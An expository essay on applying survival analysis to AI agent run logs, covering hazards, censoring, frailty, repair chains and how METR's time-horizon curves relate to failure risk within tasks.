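Restart experiments need new runs, but most developers only have logs of past runs. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, can extract more information from these logs than an overall success rate provides. Medical researchers use it to study deaths or relapses over months of follow-up. For agents, the event is failure, and time is measured in steps.

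### Hazard, survival and censoring

The hazard at a step is the chance that a run fails there, given that it has not failed before:

h(t) = P(failure at step t | no failure before step t)

The survival curve gives the share of runs that get through the first *n* steps without failing. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as a product:

S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

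If the hazard is the same at every step, the probability of surviving n steps is p^n, where p is one minus the hazard. The hazard at each step is an average over the possible histories of the runs that have survived so far. But the effect of context length is how the hazard would change for a given history if only its length were different.

To estimate the hazard at a step, an analyst divides the number of failures at that step by the number of runs still at risk, meaning those that had neither failed nor ended before it. Suppose 600 runs reach step 40, where 12 fail and 48 submit finished work. The hazard is 12/600, or 2%, and 540 runs remain at risk at step 41. Statisticians call the 48 finished runs censored, because they ended at step 40 without failing and the log doesn't show whether they would have failed later. Runs that hit a step limit without failing are also censored.

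The survival curve falls whether the hazard is constant or rising, so Serval estimated the hazard separately for each component of his ledger task. A constant hazard of 2% per step and one that rises steadily from 1% to 3% both leave about 37% of runs surviving after 50 steps. After 25 steps, the curves differ by only 8 percentage points (61% and 69%), while the standard error of a survival estimate from 15 runs is about 13 points. Mittal reports that success fell geometrically, as a constant hazard predicts, in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. With few runs at each length, such a fit could easily miss a moderate rise in the hazard.

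The calculation also assumes that censored runs would have faced the same risk as the runs that continue. This is often false for agent logs, because easy tasks finish early. Suppose half of the runs are on easy tasks, which have a hazard of 1% per step and end after 20 steps, and half are on hard tasks, which have a hazard of 5% and last 100 steps. The pooled hazard starts at 3%, falls to about 2.2%, and jumps to 5% after step 20 because only hard tasks remain, even though no run has become riskier. Estimating the hazard separately for tasks of similar required length avoids the jump.

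Crashes are also hard to classify. In one set of 58 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 26 ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the agent, and the software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Counting these runs as agent failures overstates the agent's hazard, while censoring them assumes that they were otherwise no riskier than the rest.

### Deciding when a run failed

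A log usually records only that the final result was wrong, so the analyst must decide at which step the run failed before estimating a hazard. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent searching for a flight that selects the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field, types the airport code there at step 4, recognizes the problem at step 5 and reopens the airline's site at step 8. The study marks the start of an error, its recognition and its repair as separate events. A hazard of first errors would count this run as failing at step 3, but a hazard of unrepaired errors would not count it as a failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026) points out that an unrepaired error shows that the agent did not recover, not that recovery was impossible.

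An error can occur long before the failure becomes visible. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median position of the earliest error that led to the failure was 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from that error to the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 37 of the 88 runs that human annotators had already labelled, this error came before the step they had marked as decisive. The protocol asks for the earliest relevant error, which biases the estimated positions toward the start of the run. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it shows when errors occurred but can't be used to estimate the hazard, because the denominator must include successful runs.

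A delay between an error and the failure it causes can by itself make the hazard rise. In an illustrative calculation by Wang and colleagues, a clean run picks up a hidden error with probability 0.03 at each step, and a run with a hidden error fails permanently with probability 0.05 at each step. At the first step no run has a hidden error, so the hazard of final failure is zero. If agents never repair errors, more than half of the runs that survive 100 steps have a hidden error, and the hazard is nearly 3%. Both rates are constant, but an analyst who dated each failure by when its symptoms appeared could mistake this rise for harm from a growing context.

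### A regression for the hazard

A discrete-time logistic hazard model is a logistic regression with one row for each step at which a run was at risk. The outcome is 1 if the run failed at that step and 0 otherwise. With terms for the causes discussed so far, it reads:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α(t) + β_C · log₂(tokens) + β_D · difficulty + β_E · earlier errors + u(task)

| Term | Meaning when the other terms stay fixed |
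|---|---|
| α(t) | The baseline log-odds of failing at step *t*; a rise means that later steps are riskier for reasons the other terms leave out |
| β_C | The change in log-odds for each doubling of the context |
| β_D | The change in log-odds for each unit of step difficulty |
| β_E | The change in log-odds for each earlier error in the history |
| u(task) | A random effect, shared by all runs of a task, that makes the whole task riskier or safer than its measured difficulty suggests |

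If β_C were 0.2, each doubling of the context would multiply the odds of failure by e^0.2, or about 1.22. Going from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens would raise a 1.0% hazard to 1.8%. If the hazard stayed constant over 50 steps, 61% of runs would survive at 16,000 tokens and 40% at 128,000.

A convenient measure of a step's difficulty is the log-odds of failing it when a tester poses it alone. On this scale, pure compounding corresponds to β_D = 1 with all other terms zero, meaning each step is exactly as risky in the run as in isolation. Logs do not contain this measure, so someone has to pose the steps separately. Substitutes such as the number of lines changed can miss part of the difficulty, and the estimated effect of context may then include some of the effect of difficulty.

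Whether the analyst can estimate β_E, the coefficient on earlier errors, depends on the choice of event. If the event is the first error, the analyst cannot estimate β_E because every run still at risk has zero earlier errors. The analyst must either use final failure as the event or keep runs in the data after an error and count later errors too.

An earlier error may be a sign of difficulty rather than a cause of failure. Wang and colleagues cite data on SWE-agent, a coding agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have confused the model, or the code may have been hard to edit at that point. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compares repeated runs by the same model on the same task, which removes fixed differences between tasks. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, after a call to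 a tool outside the usual set for that task, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. They accept this as support for a causal claim. However, Lee had only three runs for each combination of model and task, and acknowledges that something about a particular run could explain both unusual calls. For example, an agent that misread the request at the start would make unusual calls throughout, even if no call affected the next.

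The random effect has a similar weakness. It corresponds to what survival analysts call frailty, a hidden factor that raises or lowers a subject's risk. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) writes frailty as an exponent on the survival curve, though the event it models is task completion, not failure. With an exponent of 2, a survival chance of 80% becomes 64%. The usual random-effects regression assumes that frailty is unrelated to the other terms, but in agent logs, tasks that are hard in unmeasured ways also tend to produce long contexts, which biases β_C upwards. Giving each task its own fixed intercept avoids this assumption, but it requires several runs per task, and tasks on which no run fails contribute nothing to the estimate.

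### A published example

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) fits a simpler regression of this kind to 84,540 runs by eight language models. The task adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or two after a wait. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waited or took the smaller reward, which ended the episode. Runs in which the agent waited to the end, about 82% of the total, were censored at step 20. The regression has a separate intercept for each step and terms for the language model and the experimental conditions.

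Agents prompted with a child persona had 8.65 times the odds of ending the episode compared with agents prompted with an adult persona. Showing agents what their peers had done made almost no difference (odds ratio 0.99 for isolated agents compared with the others).

The event in this study is a choice that the rules allow, so its hazard isn't a rate of mistakes. The regression has no terms for context length, step difficulty or frailty. In Bogdanov and colleagues' formal description, the agent's choice depends only on the current observation and the questions it has just asked itself, so it is unclear whether the context grew from step to step. The study varied the amount of text only indirectly, by requiring some agents to question themselves before choosing. This raised the odds of stopping by 10%, but the added text was about that same choice. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent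 Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), which uses a similar task, likewise restricts its hazard regression to conditions that stay fixed for the whole run.

### Why logs seldom identify the context term

Adding a token count to the regression doesn't solve the problem, because in most logs the token count closely tracks the step number. If every run started with the same prompt and gained 1,000 tokens per step, the step number would determine the context length exactly, and the intercepts α(t) would absorb any effect of length. Replacing the intercepts with a straight line in step number would still give an estimate for log₂(tokens), because the logarithm is curved, but that estimate would depend entirely on the assumption that the true effect of step number is linear.

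In practice the correlation is high but not perfect. A correlation of *r* between two terms multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − r²). In the Prolog experiment, proof depth and context length had a correlation of 0.97, which makes this factor about 17, so an analyst would need about 17 times as much data to get the same precision as with uncorrelated terms. In Kim and colleagues' study of web applications, steps and prompt length also rose together across tasks. As the number of features to restore rose from one to eight, the average number of steps doubled, from 124 to 251, and the median prompt length slightly more than doubled.

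With a separate intercept for each step, the context coefficient comes from comparing runs with different context lengths at the same step number. At step 50, the run with more tokens may have had a harder bug or more failed fixes. Step difficulty and reverse causation therefore bias the estimate, and more data does not remove that bias.

An experimenter could create variation that has nothing to do with how the run is going. The following designs are proposals.

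An experimenter can vary context length at the same step by changing how much text the tools return. For example, a test runner can print either one line for each failing test or a complete log, with the setting assigned to each run at random. Ordinary logs also contain verbose and terse output, but the verbose output often comes from failing tests or large projects, which makes long contexts look more harmful than they are. Random assignment removes that bias, but the two settings still give the agent different information. If only the complete log includes the line that identifies the bug, the benefit of that line will hide some of the harm from length. The terse version should therefore keep every line that the task requires.

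Another approach is to use the sudden drop in tokens when the software compacts the history. A context might shrink from 150,000 to 15,000 tokens while the task and files stay the same. Simply comparing the hazard before and after compaction is misleading, because only runs that have become long reach this point. The experimenter could instead set the limit that triggers compaction at random, to 60,000 tokens in some runs and 120,000 in others, and compare all the runs under each limit, including those that ended before reaching it. The summary will still omit facts, and the agent may need several steps to work out where it was in the task. Both effects make the shorter context look worse, so this design is likely to understate the harm from length.

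Adding a random amount of neutral text to the start of each run would lengthen the context by the same number of tokens at every step in that run. This is a padded-context control analyzed step by step, and its weakness is again that the agent may respond differently to foreign text than to its own history.

In all these designs, the comparison should be between the assigned settings, not the runs' final token counts. The final count is partly a result of the treatment, because an agent with verbose output may need fewer steps, or may get stuck and print even more.

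### Why a pooled hazard can fall when no run becomes safer

Even a well-measured hazard can be misleading when runs differ in their underlying risk. Suppose half of the runs have a constant hazard of 0.10 per step and the other half a constant hazard of 0.01. Treating time as continuous, the share of a group that survives to step *t* is e^(−λt), where λ is its hazard, and the pooled hazard is the average over the survivors:

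h(t) = (0.10 · e^(−0.10t) + 0.01 · e^(−0.01t)) / (e^(−0.10t) + e^(−0.01t))

The fragile runs fail first, so robust runs make up a growing share of those that remain. The last column of the table shows a variant in which every run's hazard grows by about 2% per step.

| Step | Fragile runs among survivors (constant hazards) | Pooled hazard (constant hazards) | Pooled hazard (every run's hazard rising) |
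|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 29% | 0.036 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| 30 | 6% | 0.016 | 0.022 |

When each run's hazard is constant, the pooled hazard falls by more than two-thirds. An analyst could conclude that agents become more reliable as they go, although no run's hazard has changed. In the variant, every run's hazard is 82% higher at step 30 than at the start, yet the pooled hazard falls by more than half.

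A simple identity describes both cases:

slope of the pooled hazard = average slope among survivors − variance of the hazard among survivors

The variance is never negative, so this kind of mixing can only lower the pooled curve. A falling pooled hazard is therefore weak evidence that individual runs become safer. A rising one is better evidence that they become riskier, provided the rise does not come from easy tasks finishing early or from delayed symptoms. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, traces the argument to demography and survival analysis and applies it to time-horizon data, where analysts had inferred declining hazards from fitted Weibull curves.

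The pooled data of Bogdanov and colleagues have a similar shape. About 6% of agents took the smaller reward at the first opportunity, and the risk was low afterwards. Mixing eight very different models explains part of the fall. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite made 4,545 of the 13,780 episode-ending choices that the researchers classified, and GPT-4o-mini made 15. But some individual models also had an early spike. The regression's terms for each model remove differences between models, but not the differences that hidden causes create between runs of the same model.

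Heterogeneity also distorts experiments with random assignment. Suppose verbose tool output doubled the hazard of every run in the example, to 0.20 and 0.02. At step 20, the pooled hazard would be 0.025 with verbose output and 0.023 without it. The difference is only 9% because verbose output would already have eliminated most of the fragile runs, leaving mostly sturdier ones to compare. The harm would still be visible in the survival rates, which would be 34% with verbose output and 48% without. Analysts comparing two treatments should therefore report survival as well as the hazard at late steps.

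### When agents repair their errors

The calculations so far treat failure as permanent, but agents can notice and undo mistakes. A chain with two states, on track and off track, captures the difference. Let *q* be the chance of leaving the track at each step and *r* the chance of returning to it. A run that starts on track is there after *n* steps with probability

P(on track) = r/(q + r) + (q/(q + r)) · (1 − q − r)^n

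With an error rate of 0.02 and a repair rate of 0.2, the second term soon becomes negligible and the agent is on track about 91% of the time. An agent with the same error rate but no repairs would still be on track after 100 steps in only 13% of runs (0.98^100). The agent with repairs makes almost two errors in 100 steps on average, but each lasts only about five steps. Both agents would look equally unreliable if we counted only first errors.

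Repair helps less when some failures are final. In Wang and colleagues' calculation with hidden errors, adding a repair rate of 0.25 raises survival at 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Survival keeps falling beyond 100 steps because each hidden error may become permanent before the agent finds it.

Measured repair rates vary with the kind of error. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) had two models choose the next action in 191 partial runs that contained a failed tool call. The model trained by reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks corrected the call 41.4% of the time, and the base model 27.2%. Because both models started from identical histories, neither difficulty nor context length can explain the gap. With an error rate of 0.02, these repair rates would keep the agents on track 95% and 93% of the time, respectively. But failed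 tool calls usually produce an error message, so they are easier to notice than a wrong assumption.

Repair seems much rarer across whole runs. *ReflectPO* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to judge runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two sets of tool-use tasks, and found that Qwen3-8B eventually recovered from 18.74% of its erroneous steps. This figure isn't comparable to the example's repair rate of 0.2, which applies at every step and would fix about 89% of errors within ten steps. If an agent made errors at a rate of 0.02 per step, immediately repaired 18.74% of them and never repaired the rest, 19% of runs would still be on track after 100 steps, not much better than the 13% without any repair. Some of the errors that the judge marked may have been harmless, so actual success could be higher.

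Failed runs alone aren't enough to estimate how often agents repair errors, because a run whose errors are repaired ends up among the successes. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of their failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures show that systems often overlook usable evidence in runs that fail, but not how often they do so across all runs.

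### Fitting a chain to logs

Analysts can extend the two-state chain to as many states as the logs support. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, present software that groups similar steps into states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and counts how often runs move from one state to another. Two further states, success and failure, end the run. If the matrix *Q* holds the transition probabilities between working states, *R* holds each state's chance of ending in success at the next step, and *e* marks the starting state, the chance of success within *d* steps is

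success within d steps = e · (I − Q^d) · (I − Q)^(−1) · R

In the simplest case, there is one working state. If a run ends in success with probability 0.05 at each step and in failure with probability 0.02, it eventually succeeds with probability 5/7, or 71%, and succeeds within 20 steps with probability 55%. The probability of success plotted against the number of steps allowed is a rising curve. It shows how long agents need to finish a given set of tasks, not how success changes when the tasks themselves get longer.

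The method assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and that this dependence stays the same throughout a run. It therefore assigns a retry at step 10 the same risk as a retry at step 200. If a growing context made late retries riskier, the method could not represent the effect, and at best its checks would reject the fit. One check compares the predicted and observed times to success, and the other tests whether the previous state helps predict the next one once the current state is known. In 15 simulated data sets where the previous state did help, only the second check detected the problem, and it did so in all 15.

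Tran-Truong and Le tested the whole procedure on simulated logs from seven kinds of agent. They fitted each chain to 200 runs and predicted the success curve of 200 others, with errors of at most 5.3 percentage points. But the simulated runs came from chains of this type, so the test shows only that the software can recover a chain when one exists. It is still unknown whether real agent runs behave like such chains. Tran-Truong and Le say the features of each step need stable definitions before the method can be applied to real coding and customer-service runs.

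Tran-Truong and Le's analysis of repeated runs is useful even without the chain. If a task has success probability *p*, two independent runs both succeed with probability p². Averaged over tasks with different values of *p*, this is larger than the square of the average. In the example with hazards of 0.10 and 0.01, suppose the two groups are different tasks of 30 steps each. The average success rate is 40%, so if all tasks were equally hard, two runs would both succeed 16% of the time. The actual rate is 28%, and the extra 12 points show that the success probability varies between tasks. The comparison detects only differences that repeated runs of a task share, so the excess would not appear if every task had the same mixture of fragile and robust runs, for instance because the agent misreads any request half of the time.

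### Comparing runs with similar context lengths

When logs contain only one average context length per run, analysts often sort runs into bands by that length and check whether task length still affects success within each band. Kim and colleagues did this for the web applications in ProgramDistill, measuring task length by restoration depth, the number of dependent features an agent must restore. The table shows average success for all nine models, by depth and by the average size of the prompt at each step.

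| Average prompt (tokens) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 | 82.6% | 77.1% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| 80,000–120,000 | 77.0% | 58.9% | 39.5% | 22.5% |
| 120,000–200,000 | 54.5% | 68.8% | 33.3% | 23.1% |

The success rate falls with depth in every band, by 31 to 58 percentage points, and at depth 8 it is almost the same in all three. Kim and colleagues conclude that longer contexts alone cannot explain the decline. They are probably right, but the results by band are not enough to establish it, because prompt size depends partly on how the run went.

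Comparing runs within the same band of context length can make deep tasks look easier than shallow ones, because it can match struggling runs on shallow tasks with smooth runs on deep ones. Suppose, in an invented example, that context length has no effect on success. On shallow tasks, smooth runs use 50,000 tokens and succeed 95% of the time, while struggling runs use 100,000 and succeed 40% of the time. On deep tasks, smooth runs use 100,000 tokens and succeed 60% of the time, while struggling runs use 150,000 and succeed 10% of the time. Among runs with 100,000 tokens, deep tasks have the higher success rate, 60% against 40%, even though depth lowers success for both smooth and struggling runs.

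This kind of selection would make the effect of depth in Kim and colleagues' data look smaller than it is. The opposite bias is also possible. A run on a deep task may have a small prompt because the agent gave up early or never looked at some of the features. The bands also mix the nine models, whose overall success ranges from 22% to 84% and which may differ in how much they read.

Within each depth, larger prompts were associated with slightly lower success, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.05. When the researchers measured prompt size and score relative to the average for the same task, the correlation became weakly positive, at +0.11. This removes differences between tasks, but the runs being compared still came largely from different models. GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model, also made by far the most observations of the applications. A few models that observe often and succeed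 often could produce a positive correlation even if extra text did some harm. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in scores.

Depth also changed the agents' behavior. The code to restore grew by a factor of 9.3 from depth 1 to depth 8, while the number of steps only doubled. Agents spent an average of 124 steps on a single feature but 31 per feature in a chain of eight, and they looked at the working copy about 75% less often per feature. Some of the decline may come from this reduced checking, whether or not the long context caused agents to check less.

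The scores also show roughly where chains broke. Besides full success, Kim and colleagues recorded the share of features that worked before the first broken one. Among failed runs on tasks with at least two features, this share works out at about 37% for GPT-6 Astra, 21% for Claude Opus 5 and 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the first break were equally likely at every feature, the share would average 25% for chains of two and 44% for chains of eight. Breaks were therefore concentrated near the start of the chain for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their risk did not necessarily fall as the run went on, because the test may replay features in a different order from the one the agent worked in, and one mistake in a shared part of the application can break the first feature and everything after it.

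A stronger analysis of these logs would record when the agent made the change that broke each feature and use the prompt size just before that change, because the agent's later struggles cannot affect that size. It would also compare repeated runs by the same model on the same task.

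## What a time-horizon curve shows about failure within a task

The best-known measurements of success against task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length in human time, which is how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which it succeeds half of the time. Because success falls as human time grows, several analysts have treated METR's curve as a survival curve and inferred from it how an agent's risk of failure changes while it works. Zhao showed in November 2026 that the curve cannot support such inferences, although METR's repeated runs of the same tasks provide some of the missing information.

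### How METR builds the curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take many hours. One eight-hour task is to get a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts became the task's human time. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt was scored automatically as a success or failure.

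For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the logarithm of human time:

success = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is the human time of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. With natural logarithms, the same curve can be written as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve. The success rate is 50% at *t* = *h* for any β. An agent with a two-hour horizon and β = 1 would complete 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

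In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and raises the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, mostly because of the change in tasks and random variation between runs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements again in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The survival analyses discussed here all use the earlier data.

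Each point on a time-horizon curve represents a different set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the curve as the average success rate over tasks with human time *t*, drawn from some distribution of tasks. The eight-hour tasks aren't longer versions of the one-hour tasks, so the curve compares an agent's results on different tasks of different lengths and doesn't follow any run from beginning to end.

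The horizontal axis doesn't measure the agent's steps or tokens either. METR's methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty, not of how long an agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go. A task that takes a person four hours may therefore produce a shorter context than a one-hour task, if the first requires one clever program and the second requires reading a hundred files.

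METR also excludes tasks that split easily into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Excluding divisible tasks makes the suite more realistic, but it rules out the chains of equally easy steps that would hold difficulty constant as length grows.

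### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest survival model for these data. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, so success falls exponentially:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon *h* is then a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the chance of success. Errors compound as they do over steps, except that length is measured in minutes of human time.

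In this model, the horizon at success rate *p* is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes; METR estimated 15. Ord judged that the exponential curve fit about as well overall as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

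In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard was really constant by fitting Weibull curves, the standard next step in complexity:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale *s* sets how quickly success falls overall, and the shape κ sets whether the hazard stays constant (κ = 1), rises (κ > 1) or falls (κ < 1) as *t* increases. With κ = 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% each time *t* doubles. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for the people who attempted the tasks. He concluded that the risk of failure falls as agents go on, and that it falls faster for people, perhaps because they correct their errors better.

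Hamilton was cautious about the result. He noted that task length and task difficulty are almost the same thing in these data. The Weibull curve also fitted no better overall than METR's log-logistic curve, since each was the better fit for seven of the models.

Ord nevertheless changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. If he is right, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

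The choice of curve matters most at high reliability levels. The table gives the horizons of an agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks. The Weibull column uses κ = 0.6, which Ord considers typical of agents.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 1 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 minutes | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
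| 90% | 18 minutes | 13 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 104 seconds | 73 seconds | 6 seconds |

At 99%, the Weibull horizon in this example is about a twelfth of the log-logistic one. For the curves fitted to METR's data, Ord gives a ratio of one to twenty and says the data don't show which curve to prefer. The gap depends heavily on the fitted shapes. If both curves had to give an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, κ would be about 0.82 and the 99% horizons would be 41 and 73 seconds, less than a factor of two apart.

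METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. More runs of the existing tasks would therefore not be enough. Kwa and colleagues judged that their data could not support even a 95% horizon.

### Why the same curve fits falling, constant and rising hazards

The argument for a falling hazard works only if a curve across different tasks shows what happens within each one. Ord had warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that it might not, because mixing tasks with different constant hazards makes the pooled hazard fall, as in the earlier example of fragile and robust runs.

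With β = 1, this can be worked out exactly. Treated as a survival curve, METR's formula has a hazard of 1/(h + t). For a horizon of 120 minutes, that is 0.83% per minute at the start and half as much after two hours. Now suppose that each task has its own constant hazard λ, and that λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate is then

average of e^(−λt) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

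This is METR's curve with β = 1. An analyst would see the hazard halve over two hours of human time, even though it stays constant within each task.

Zhao generalizes this with a model in which each task has a hidden difficulty *Z*, the frailty of survival analysis. The chance of completing a task is

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k)

The shape *k* describes the hazard within a task, whereas κ describes the curve across tasks. The hazard falls during a task if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* equals 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Zhao allows *Z* to have any distribution, as long as it is the same for short and long tasks.

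Zhao proves that this model can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if *k* is at least β. A curve with β = 0.8 is therefore compatible with slightly falling hazards (*k* = 0.9), constant hazards and steeply rising ones (*k* = 3). The steeper the rise within tasks, the more the tasks must differ to produce the same curve. No amount of data from single runs can distinguish these cases, because they all predict the same success rate at each length.

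A slope β of at most 1 means that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, so most of their curves are ambiguous in this way. If β is above 1, only rising hazards fit Zhao's model. His estimates for two leading models in METR's first release were slightly above 1 (1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5), but he gives no margin of error for them.

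The same reasoning applies to Hamilton's fits. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 shows only that *k* is at least 0.6. Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varying difficulty, and the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53. The low κ for people could also come from mixing, since METR's human data combine people of different ability. The comparison of κ between people and agents is therefore weak evidence that people correct errors better.

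### What two runs of the same task reveal

METR runs each agent several times on each task, and these repetitions contain information that the curve leaves out. If the hazard is constant, two separate runs of length *t* are as likely to both succeed as a single run of length 2*t* is to succeed. For example, if an agent completes a one-hour task 70% of the time, two separate runs both succeed 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). A single run would also succeed 49% of the time if the task continued at the same hazard for another hour.

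This holds for every task with a constant hazard, easy or hard, so it also holds for the average over them. An analyst can plot the chance that one run succeeds and the chance that two runs both succeed against human time on a logarithmic scale. Under constant hazards, the second curve is the first curve shifted by exactly one doubling of human time. Differences in difficulty between tasks change the shape of both curves but not the distance between them.

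If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour is riskier than the first. Success at two hours is then lower than 49%, and a single run reaches 49% at some length short of two hours. The curves are less than one doubling apart. If the hazard falls, they are more than one doubling apart. In Zhao's model,

P(two runs both succeed at t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

The distance between the curves is 1/*k* doublings. With *k* = 2, succeeding at both of two one-hour tasks is as likely as succeeding at one task of about 85 minutes.

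At the length where an agent succeeds half of the time, there are two extremes. If every task is a coin toss, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, both runs succeed 50% of the time, because the second run always has the same result as the first. The curve for single runs is at 50% in both cases. The table gives values between these extremes for a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8.

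| Hazard within each task | k | Distance between the curves | Two successes at the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 1.25 doublings | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 1 doubling | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 0.5 doublings | 43% |
| Every task always or never solved | No finite value | 0 | 50% |

The coin-toss case is missing from the table because, in this model, tasks of identical difficulty would produce a Weibull curve, not a log-logistic one.

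METR's description of GPT-5 allows a rough check of the table. METR reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours (around GPT-5's horizon at the time), the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded about half the time on the mixed third, two runs at the same task would both succeed roughly 40% of the time. That estimate lies between the rows for constant and rising hazards, but it rests on few tasks, and GPT-5's curve was steeper than the one in the table.

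### The results from METR's data

Zhao applied the test to the run-by-run data that METR published for both releases. He first fitted the usual logistic curve to success on single runs. For each task, he then computed the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded, and found how far, in doublings, the fitted curve had to move to match those shares. This distance is the estimate of 1/k. He obtained 95% intervals by repeating the analysis on resampled groups of related tasks.

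Five models in the first release had a horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table uses only pairs of runs from different batches.

| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Estimate of 1/k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.76 |
| o3 | 107 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 121 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 132 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 195 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.61 |

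All five intervals lie below one, which suggests rising hazards. GPT-5's estimate corresponds to a *k* of about 3.3. At that value, going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task would multiply the total risk by about ten, compared with two under a constant hazard.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the Weibull form within tasks. Zhao proves that if the average hazard up to each length stays level or falls as the length grows, the two curves are at least one doubling apart everywhere. An interval entirely below one doubling is therefore evidence against both constant and falling average hazards, but not evidence that the hazard rises at every point in a task.

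The results from the second release are less consistent. The next table shows, for several versions of the analysis, how many of the leading models had intervals entirely below one.

| Version of the analysis | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches only | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Every task weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
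| Only tasks whose human time METR measured | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks whose human time someone estimated | Not possible | 0 of 6 |

The result for the second release disappears when the tasks are split by whether their human times were measured or estimated. Part of this could be lost precision, since each group has fewer tasks. But the estimates of 1/k also changed. Across all eligible models, not just the leading ones, the median was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with measured times and 0.98 with estimated times, which is almost exactly what a constant hazard predicts. Zhao suggests two possible causes, errors in the human times and a mix of task types that changes with length, but has not established either.

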